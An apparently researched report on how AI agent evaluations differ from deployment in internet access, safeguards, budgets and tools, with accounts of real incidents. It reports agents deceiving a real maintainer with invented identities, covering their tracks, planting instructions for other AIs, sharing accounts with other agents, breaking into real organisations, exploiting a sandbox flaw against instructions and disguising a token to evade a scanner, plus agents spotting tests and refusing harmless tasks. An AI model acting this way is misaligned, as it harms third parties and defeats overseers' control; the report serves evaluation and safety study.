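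Hiding where a task came from doesn't reliably stop agents from finding the answer online. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, agents found the original change in 31% of runs even though the researchers had masked the project's identity. The benchmark now blocks internet access for this reason. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. A search result may reveal only the benchmark's name, give helpful context for the question, or state the answer.

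As with forbidden shortcuts, an answer that an agent finds online should count only if the agent could also find one in deployment. Nobody has published the documentation for a new program, but the weights of capable public models are online, along with instructions for running them. An evaluator who cuts off internet access in a replication test to stop agents from looking things up removes an affordance that a real agent would have.

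### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what some agents did when they had a hard task and an open internet connection. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two. Each agent had to break through simulated networks to reach a protected piece of data. AISI left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

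On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and discovered that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. When staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all since 25 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
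|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

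The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. AISI also says that in several cases failure and success were close, the outcome depended on people being watchful, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Agents also used the connection to help one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a credential that another company's agent had exposed publicly. Although AISI had started these runs separately, internet access meant that one agent could use an affordance another had acquired days earlier.

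### How AISI explains it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the task. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but they kept looking for ways to complete it, and some of the ways they found involved deception. AISI also names several conditions that contributed.

The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

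The connection was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. (It has since begun to tighten its network controls.)

Finally, nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to manipulate people. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but not what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with safety training.

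AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that one agent carried on after realising it was on the "real GitHub", which hosted the open-source project.

Outside experts draw different lessons from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several companies repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the companies had strong incentives to prevent this. Mitchell's point is a reason not to infer much about agents with harmless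 jobs, but the pattern Hobbhahn describes is still a reason not to rely on an agent to stay within limits that nobody has enforced.

### Routes that a closed test cannot reveal

A closed cyber range has no maintainers to persuade, no public accounts to open and no messages from earlier agents. If AISI had run the same models offline, the results would have shown whether the models solved the range, but not that one of them could sustain a deception against a real person over a long run. Evaluators can simulate some of these routes, as METR did in 2023 when its staff played the victim of a phishing email. But they can simulate only the routes they think of, and AISI did not expect the deception.

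The incident suggests that some agents will look for help from outside services, people and other agents without being told to. A list of what an agent could do offline would therefore leave out much of what it would attempt online. The incident doesn't show that the connection raised the agents' scores, because the most serious attempts failed and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't need its two actions to complete the task.

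Agents with internet access misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, but that 8% rate depends heavily on which models AISI ran. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero in the 44 runs of other models, although zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary deployment. The agents were told to attack something, the usual filters were off, and some prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means. A coding agent fixing a bug has a different goal and usually has a solution available. AISI says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

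The rate in deployment is therefore unknown and may not be negligible. Transformer notes that deployed agents do have internet access, and that some customers and company employees can use models without the usual safeguards. Even a very low rate per run could produce many incidents across millions of runs.

### When a test is less closed than its designers think

AISI knew that its agents were online, but other evaluators have been mistaken about this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes hacking tests that Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular. The agents had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

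Anthropic discovered this only because it reviewed its own tests after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had gained outside access and pooled their work. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It was looking for the hidden data when it came across real systems, and at first it took them for part of the exercise. In none of the six runs had it deliberately tried to escape the test. The three models involved reacted differently as evidence built up that the systems were real.

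| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real but continued; in two runs, decided that the real company must be part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

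In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The agents obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The agent treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged.

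The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic says is consistent with improvement. It also warns that these were three isolated cases, not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario and different clues, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The Mythos 5 run also shows how internet access can make up for the lack of another affordance, in this case money. The agent needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways to get money for one, but they all failed. It then found a free email service that let it open the account anyway. An evaluator who relied on withholding money to block the agent would have been wrong.

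OpenAI reports a similar incident in Irregular's tests. One of its models, also told that it was offline, broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff had checked the name but missed the little-known website. The site lacked several common protections, so Irregular doesn't think the break-in reveals anything notable about a particular model. According to Scientific American, Meta has disclosed that its own testing error put one of its models online, and the model exploited a flaw at another company.

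These incidents were rare. Anthropic's six runs are about 0.004% of those it reviewed, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. AISI's 8% is roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. AISI counted any out-of-scope action in one difficult test where every agent was online, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across a large, varied set of runs, many of which may never have had a working internet connection.

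Irregular adds that agents usually left the simulation late, often after hundreds of turns. The effect of internet access therefore depended on the length of the run. A small token budget would have ended many of these runs before the agent left, and an evaluator who checked only short runs would have judged the environment safe.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity official, told Scientific American that people have wrongly lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. Martin said that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases.

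### What a mistaken setting does to the result

The internet access an evaluator intends to give an agent can differ from the access the machine actually has and from the access the agent believes it has. Each kind of mismatch distorts the evaluation's result differently.

If a test meant to be offline actually has internet access, a success does not show that the agent could do the task offline, because it may have used the connection. If the agent knew it was online and still failed, the failure is stronger evidence of inability than the evaluator realises. An agent that believes it is offline may never try the connection, so the test can underestimate what it could do with internet access as much as an offline test would.

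A false belief also makes the agent's conduct hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a real company while thinking the company is fictional has shown that it can carry out the attack, but not that it would knowingly choose to. Anthropic says Claude might have behaved differently around real systems if the prompt had told it that it was online.

Most mismatches are less dramatic. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) turned off web search in Codex but later found that its agents could still reach it through a connected app. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. Although this was only 0.18% of runs, the paper excluded every block that contained one, and there was not enough computing budget to repeat the whole evaluation. *DoGBench* had a similar problem with access to other agents instead of the web. In 6% of runs of the earlier version, an agent copied from another agent's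 saved work because the two were on the same machine.

Many tests don't specify what network access the agent actually has. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys tests in which agents repair security flaws and finds none that enforces isolation at the network level. Some restrict what the agent's tools can do, and others leave isolation to whoever builds the scaffold. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) instead monitored network access during a hacking benchmark to make sure that the agent had not looked up known flaws.

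When a benchmark is built from old flaws, an agent with internet access can look up the published fixes. Two evaluators could therefore report very different scores for the same model on the same tasks because only one scaffold allowed web access. Both scores would be correct, but only the offline one would indicate how well the agent could fix a flaw that nobody had fixed before.

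## When do tests allow more than deployments do?

Tests can also make an agent look more capable than it would be in deployment. Evaluators may switch off safeguards, set clearer tasks than users do, and leave out the parts of the internet that try to block bots.

### Safeguards that evaluators remove

In a commercial product, safeguards can stop a dangerous request even if the model is able to carry it out. The developer may run a safety classifier, a filter outside the model that blocks dangerous requests or outputs. If a request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to turn down some kinds of work. If the model complies, the product may hold individual actions until a person or a second model approves them.

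Evaluators who want to measure a model's abilities remove these barriers where they can. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for its July tests, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. In almost all tests, agents can act without waiting for a person's approval.

Refusals alone cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% in Palisade's replication experiment. If the refused runs had gone as well as the rest, a version trained never to refuse might have scored about twice as high as the ordinary model.

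Deployed agents also refuse much milder requests. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that *Claude* in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, refused 20 times to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. Skyvern, another browser agent, sometimes entered made-up login details when it faced a CAPTCHA. Developers therefore can't assume that two models will refuse the same requests.

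These barriers matter less for an agent acting on its own than for a person misusing one. An agent that decides by itself to copy its scaffold to another machine has no request to refuse. A company's classifier covers only the models that the company runs, so it doesn't cover an open-weight model that an agent installs elsewhere, as Palisade's agents did. A filter for dangerous requests might not block the installation either, because installing a model on a server looks much like ordinary technical work. For these routes, a test without classifiers allows barely more than the deployment does.

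### Clear instructions, feedback and large budgets

Test tasks usually specify what the agent should produce and how to tell whether it has succeeded. METR calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real work. Palisade named the machine to attack in its prompt. An agent without such a prompt would have to choose a target and decide what to do next.

Some tests, such as AISI's hacking tests, also tell the agent when it has succeeded, so their scores can overstate how well it would do without that feedback. But a deployed agent may get more help than a tested one, because its user can step in. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers gave agents. Success rates that count such tasks overstate what an agent can do alone.

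It is less clear that tests allow more spending than deployments do. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, far more than one of AISI's long hacking runs cost. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the figure for September at $1,500, and it rose again in October. A budget that seemed very high when an evaluator designed a test may be ordinary by the time the results appear.

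For everyday errands, by contrast, agents can cost more in tests than most people would pay. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents do tasks such as shopping and booking appointments on real websites. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $7.51 per task and succeeded a third of the time, or about $23 per completed errand.

### What happens when people review the code

The best evidence that clean tasks make agents look more capable than they are comes from software, where researchers can compare automatic tests with human judgment of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in a simple ReAct scaffold on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent never saw, in 38% of runs. METR then read 15 of the submissions,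 each for a different issue, and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

Eleven of those 15 submissions had already failed the automatic tests, so only four provide evidence about whether code that passes tests also passes review. None of the four passed review, but with so few cases the true pass rate could be as high as about 60%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

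A much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), followed in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written submissions, covering 95 issues, without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written submissions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

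Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the issues vary little in length. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the faults, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable code.

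Newer models still fall short on hard issues. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and set out what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any essential requirement, and otherwise its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50, so the shortfall depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

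Scores have since risen from 34.3%. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October on the hardest 100 tasks. This score is from a revised version of the benchmark, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

Some of these failures would not matter to an agent acting on its own. In one FrontierCode task, Opus 4.8 wrote warning messages that displayed correctly, but it failed the task because a later change to the program could have separated the lines of a message. Maintainers have good reason to care about that, but an agent writing a script to install a copy of itself only needs the script to work once, and nobody will review its documentation. Maintainers' decisions are therefore a better guide to how useful an agent is to a software project than to how dangerous it is, although faults in the core function matter in both cases.

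In ordinary use, people accept most of what coding agents submit. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 25,264 agent submissions from mid-2025, about 81% of which were merged. But in 79% of cases a single developer reviewed the agent's work and contributed changes to it, so the merge rate partly measures the developer's work. Merged code can also be ineffective. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 18 of 30 merged fixes meant to speed up programs did so, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

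### Obstacles on the open web

An agent that wants to open an account, rent a server or receive a payment has to get past systems designed to stop bots and fraud. Benchmarks often leave these systems out. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) explains that the designers of WebVoyager, a popular test of web agents, tried to exclude sites with CAPTCHAs. This has become harder as more sites use them. Some evaluations count a CAPTCHA as a failure, while others don't report such cases.

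Visual puzzles stopped many earlier agents. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40% of the puzzles, while people solved 93.3%. *AgentBay* (2025) reports a lower failure rate of 36% on different puzzles, and that a person who took over needed only 15 to 20 seconds. A user at the computer can therefore get the agent past a puzzle that might end an unattended run.

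ClawBench tests agents on 153 tasks across 144 live websites. A person completed each task in the same setup before any agent tried it. The researchers intercepted the final request, such as an order, so that the site never received it. Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. On 44% of the tasks, all eight models failed. Failed runs were often longer than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6, for example, took a median of 120 actions when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. Many agents kept retrying pages that blocked bots, but others refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the final click, so bot detection doesn't fully explain the low scores. The models are from early 2026, and current agents may do better.

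Many sites no longer show a puzzle and instead silently judge whether the visitor's browser and account look trustworthy. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on the agent by changing only the browser it used. On two widely used systems, two agents got in 0 times out of 20 with a fresh browser, and did no better when signed in to a new account. With a browser and account that had a long history of normal use, they got in 18 to 20 times.

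An established account is thus a powerful affordance. A personal agent that works in its user's own browser may have one from the start, while an agent that has to open new accounts does not. ClawBench gave its agents fresh browser profiles, so on some sites it may have allowed them less than a deployment in a user's browser would.

There is much less evidence on identity checks and fraud detection. ClawBench left out tasks that required a government ID or a code sent to a phone. In Anthropic's tests, the Mythos 5 agent that lacked a phone number found a workaround, but a bank or a cloud provider might have stricter checks. Systems that people actively monitor may be even harder to get past. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found agents significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering work whose progress is easy to check.

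### Does generosity in one respect make up for a restriction in another?

A missing affordance can matter even in a test with no classifiers and a huge token budget, although a developer might argue that such generous conditions make up for it. In an invented example, an agent has to rent a server, which requires getting past any classifier, completing the technical setup and paying.

| | Gets past the classifier | Completes the setup | Pays | Chance of success |
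|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: no classifier, large budget, no means of payment | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment: classifier, smaller budget, saved payment card | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The test allows more than deployment does at two of the three stages, but an agent that would succeed about a fifth of the time in deployment still scores zero on it. Raising the token budget further wouldn't change that score, because extra tokens wouldn't give the agent a server.

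The result changes if the agent can find a free trial 30% of the time. It would then succeed in 27% of test runs, and the test would slightly overestimate its chances in deployment. Generous test conditions can therefore offset a restriction that only makes the task harder, but not one that removes something the agent needs and can't replace. Even when they can offset a restriction, the evaluator has to know how large each effect is.

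The experiment by Ousat and colleagues is a real example of this. An evaluator who gave either agent a fresh browser would have recorded 20 failures out of 20 and might have blamed the model. The same model succeeded nearly every time with the established account and no further training.

### Can an agent make up for low reliability by trying again?

An agent that can try many times may be dangerous even if it usually fails, which makes METR's review results less reassuring. If an agent writes usable code once in ten tries, it can keep the working version and discard the rest.

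More attempts don't help with a task the agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did on many tasks near its horizon. The agents with fresh browsers would probably also have kept failing after the twentieth attempt.

The agent also has to recognise which attempt worked. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a merged fix also passed on the unfixed program, so passing them did not show that the fix worked. An agent relying on such tests might mistake a bad attempt for a working one and stop there.

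Repeated attempts work much better for breaking into computers, because the agent can usually tell when it has succeeded and there are many possible targets. They work less well for opening accounts and making payments, because a site that detects one suspicious attempt can block the account or card the agent needs for the next.

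## How can evaluators and rules account for the difference?

A company can change a product in a few days, long after running the tests that justified its release. Suppose a coding agent works offline, in one project folder, while its user is present. Before release, evaluators tested whether it could obtain a machine with GPUs, install a public language model there and keep the model running. The agent worked in a closed container with a limit of 2 million tokens and failed all 40 attempts. Three months after release, the company gives the agent internet access and lets users schedule background runs. The agent can now start every hour with nobody present and read its notes from the previous run.

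The model's weights have not changed, but the 40 failures may no longer be good evidence of what it can do. The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators have five methods for checking whether the failures still apply.

### Test with the deployment's own affordances

The most direct method is to test a copy of the updated product, including its scaffold, default permissions, internet connection, hourly schedule and notes. The copy should also include what is usually on a user's computer, such as old projects and saved keys, because a deployed agent may find and use them.

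Testing an agent in a copy of its deployment takes a lot of work. Each attempt takes as long as real use, somebody has to watch the connection, and the evaluators need accounts that the agent can misuse without hurting anyone. A copy also covers only one configuration, so the company would have to test the most permissive settings it allows too.

An agent that fails every test run may still be likely to succeed when it runs repeatedly in the background. If it fails 40 runs in the copied product, its true success rate could still be about 7% per run. At that rate, an agent that starts every hour would succeed at least once on more than 80% of days. To show with 95% confidence that the daily chance of success is below 5%, evaluators would need about 1,400 runs without a success. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps notes.

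### Add affordances one at a time

If the agent now succeeds in a test that copies the whole product, the company can't tell from the score which of the two changes to reverse. The evaluators can find out by testing each change separately and then both together. The table counts a day of background runs as one attempt.

| | Single session | Background runs |
|---|---|---|
| **No internet access** | 0% | 0% |
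| **Internet access** | 10% | 40% |

Evaluators who added each affordance separately to the original setup would see a gain of 10 points from internet access and none from background runs. They might approve background runs as harmless, even though they quadruple the success rate of an agent with internet access. The reason could be that the agent needs a download too slow to finish in a single session.

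Testing every combination of affordances avoids this mistake, but each added affordance doubles the number of setups, so five affordances need 32. Evaluators can instead test seven setups: one with none of the five, one with all five, and five with a different affordance missing each time. This smaller set fails when one affordance can replace another. If the agent can get a server with either a saved payment card or a free trial, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

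Small effects are also hard to detect. With 50 attempts in each of two setups and success rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 770 attempts per setup.

### Extend the budget until results level off

A limit of 2 million tokens per run doesn't cap an agent's total use when runs repeat. An agent that starts every hour gets 168 runs a week, or up to 336 million tokens, and can use its notes to continue the same attempt from one run to the next. Evaluators should therefore link test runs through notes and raise the total token budget across them until the success rate stops rising.

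They need to restore the internet connection first, because the offline agent's curve would be flat at any budget.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends that evaluations reflect how long agents run in real deployment. Such evaluations take time as well as money, since realistically simulating a week of background runs takes a week. Evaluators could save time by starting each run as soon as the last one ends, but that would leave no time between runs for a reply to an email to arrive or a new account to become active.

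### Complete a blocked stage and test the rest

When internet access is too risky, evaluators can give the agent what it would have obtained online. For example, they could supply a machine with GPUs and the model's files, block network access, and test whether the agent can install the model and keep it running.

METR described a version of this method in its 2024 elicitation guidelines, which sort failures into three kinds. *Spurious* failures are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. *Tradeoffs* can be fixed, but the fix would cause problems elsewhere. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully, but checking less would hurt it on other tasks. After a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the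 problem and rerun the task, count the run as a success, or patch over the failure and let the agent continue from that point.

METR's guidelines classify failures caused by several kinds of missing affordances as spurious. Examples include a sandbox that is accidentally too strict, a software library that is no longer available, and websites that block the agent because it behaves like a bot. The guidelines don't settle how to treat failures caused by a connection that evaluators withheld on purpose, but the same reasoning applies, because these failures don't reflect the model's ability either.

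If the agent, given the machine and the files, gets the model running in 12 of 40 attempts, its success rate on the remaining stages is about 30% (95% interval: 18% to 45%), and the original 40 failures are not useful evidence about the online product. If it fails all 40 attempts even with this help, the evidence of inability is much stronger, subject to the earlier caveats about other routes. Neither result shows how often the agent could get the machine by itself.

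The main requirement is skilled labour, because somebody has to find the point where each run stopped and prepare a realistic state beyond it. METR asked evaluators to read every final test run that fell short of the best score and describe why it did. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Even so, one of its proposals would help readers judge a result today. Evaluators would declare that their safety margin is large enough, and another team would later try to beat their score.

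### Retest when the deployment gains tools or permissions

These results describe the product as it was on the day of the test. The company has to retest when the product changes, but coding agents change too often for it to repeat every test. A record of where failed runs stopped helps it decide which changes need a new test. If 30 of the 40 offline runs stopped at a download, the company needs to retest before switching on internet access, but probably not before adding a tool for formatting text.

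A new model can require a retest even if the settings stay the same. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for very long tasks that it had begun to use internally. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post its NanoGPT speedrun results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked it for using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

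OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed such behaviour. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second Codex session with a flag that loosened its restrictions, though it didn't need the flag.

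OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This approach finds problems nobody thought to test for, but only after they have happened. It suits failures that a company can notice and reverse, but is much less suited to an agent that might copy itself to machines the company doesn't control. A replay is also imperfect because the model may not repeat the same action.

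Evaluators can also retest on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically instead of with each public release. Scheduled tests can catch changes to internal agents that no product launch would reveal, but months can pass between an agent getting a new permission and the next test.

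### METR's condition about affordances

In November 2025, METR assumed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max brought "no risk-critical changes to affordances", relying partly on statements from OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

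The assessment also included a safety margin for progress over the next six months. METR estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's past models, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models internally before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too short for an agent to acquire, maintain and defend the resources for replication.

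Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the margin was large enough, because in June METR had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare it with.

The margin allowed for better models but not for wider access. METR was reassured because agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, and it mentions agents that solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This gap in performance is a good reason to discount a high score, but it doesn't protect against an affordance that was missing from the test.

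At least one developer also promises, in its August 2025 safety framework, to include "appropriate safety margins" in its evaluations. Outsiders can check this promise only if the developer also publishes the size of the margins and the changes they are meant to cover.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement that tests match deployments. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how they can comply. Under the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), risk assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the software around the model (the scaffold) and "the computing resources available at inference time", which include the token budget.

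An appendix to the Code is more specific about elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and "the model's expected use context". The institute's examples include adapting the model's computing power, scaffold and tools. A company that plans to sell an agent with a shell and internet access therefore can't rely only on a test of the bare model.

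The word "expected" leaves a gap. The company in the example expected offline use when it released its agent, so an offline test would have matched. Whether the changes three months later call for more testing depends on another part of the Code (Samwald et al.), which requires companies to run extra, lighter evaluations at trigger points. A company may define these points by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Internet access is clearly a new affordance, and background runs add inference compute.

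But the items in that list are examples, and each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points. The lighter evaluations also don't have to follow the appendix that contains the matching rule, so a company could respond to a new affordance with a quick automated test in the old scaffold. Worrying results would require it to widen the assessment or run a full one, but a test without the new affordance might not produce any.

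The chapter also applies to model providers, not to AI systems as such. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model and adds new tools would usually fall outside it, although the model's provider should consider such uses if they are foreseeable. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

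Following the Code is voluntary. Companies can show compliance with the Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which also says that the Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing the Code brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

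In the United States, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. These are commitments to outside evaluation, not rules about the tools and budget an agent must have during testing.

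### Why a test can't be identical to a deployment

A company cannot exactly match an agent's affordances in testing to those in deployment. A useful deployment has to let the agent affect the world, while a test of a possibly dangerous agent has to limit the harm it can do, since testing it without any limits would amount to deploying it.

Evaluators can often account for the difference when measuring capability. They can let an agent complete an order on a real shop's website and intercept only the final request, as ClawBench did. Other steps are harder to test realistically. A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to deceive than a real one, and evaluators can't test a takeover of other people's servers on the real internet.

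The limit is more serious for measuring inclination. An agent that notices it is in a test may behave well or underperform for that reason. Even an agent that can't recognise every test could behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when the situation is clearly real. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of past deployments, and today's agents are far from infallible at telling tests from real use. The Claude agents that broke into real organisations at first thought the organisations were part of an exercise. But without records of how an agent behaves in deployment, it is hard to check whether it can tell a test from real use.

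AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* shows how much a sandbox can reveal. AISI told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out all it could about its environment. At first the agent had no outside network access except to language models through an internal proxy. It identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history from a list of over a thousand model names. Each time AISI hid something, the agent found another route to the same information. It also concluded that it was in a test. Because AISI had asked it to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often agents investigate unprompted. Removing more detail may not help, because an unusually empty computer also looks like a test.

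Mistakes in realistic tests can be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission to the NanoGPT speedrun, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records built on its method. The disclosure was harmless and even useful in this case, but a leaked exploit would have done harm.

After its July 2026 incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of having it by default. It is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, similar to those it already used in its other evaluations, and adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Evaluators must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance how far it could go. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

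These controls are sensible, but each one removes an affordance that some deployed agents have. Evaluators could partly make up for this by logging every blocked request. If the agent in the example tried to open an account with a server company and the network blocked it, the evaluators could supply a simulated account and continue the test. The log wouldn't include routes that the agent never tried because it assumed they were closed.

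### What embedded assessors can see

Outside evaluators have usually had to rely on a developer's account of what its agents can access. That began to change in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

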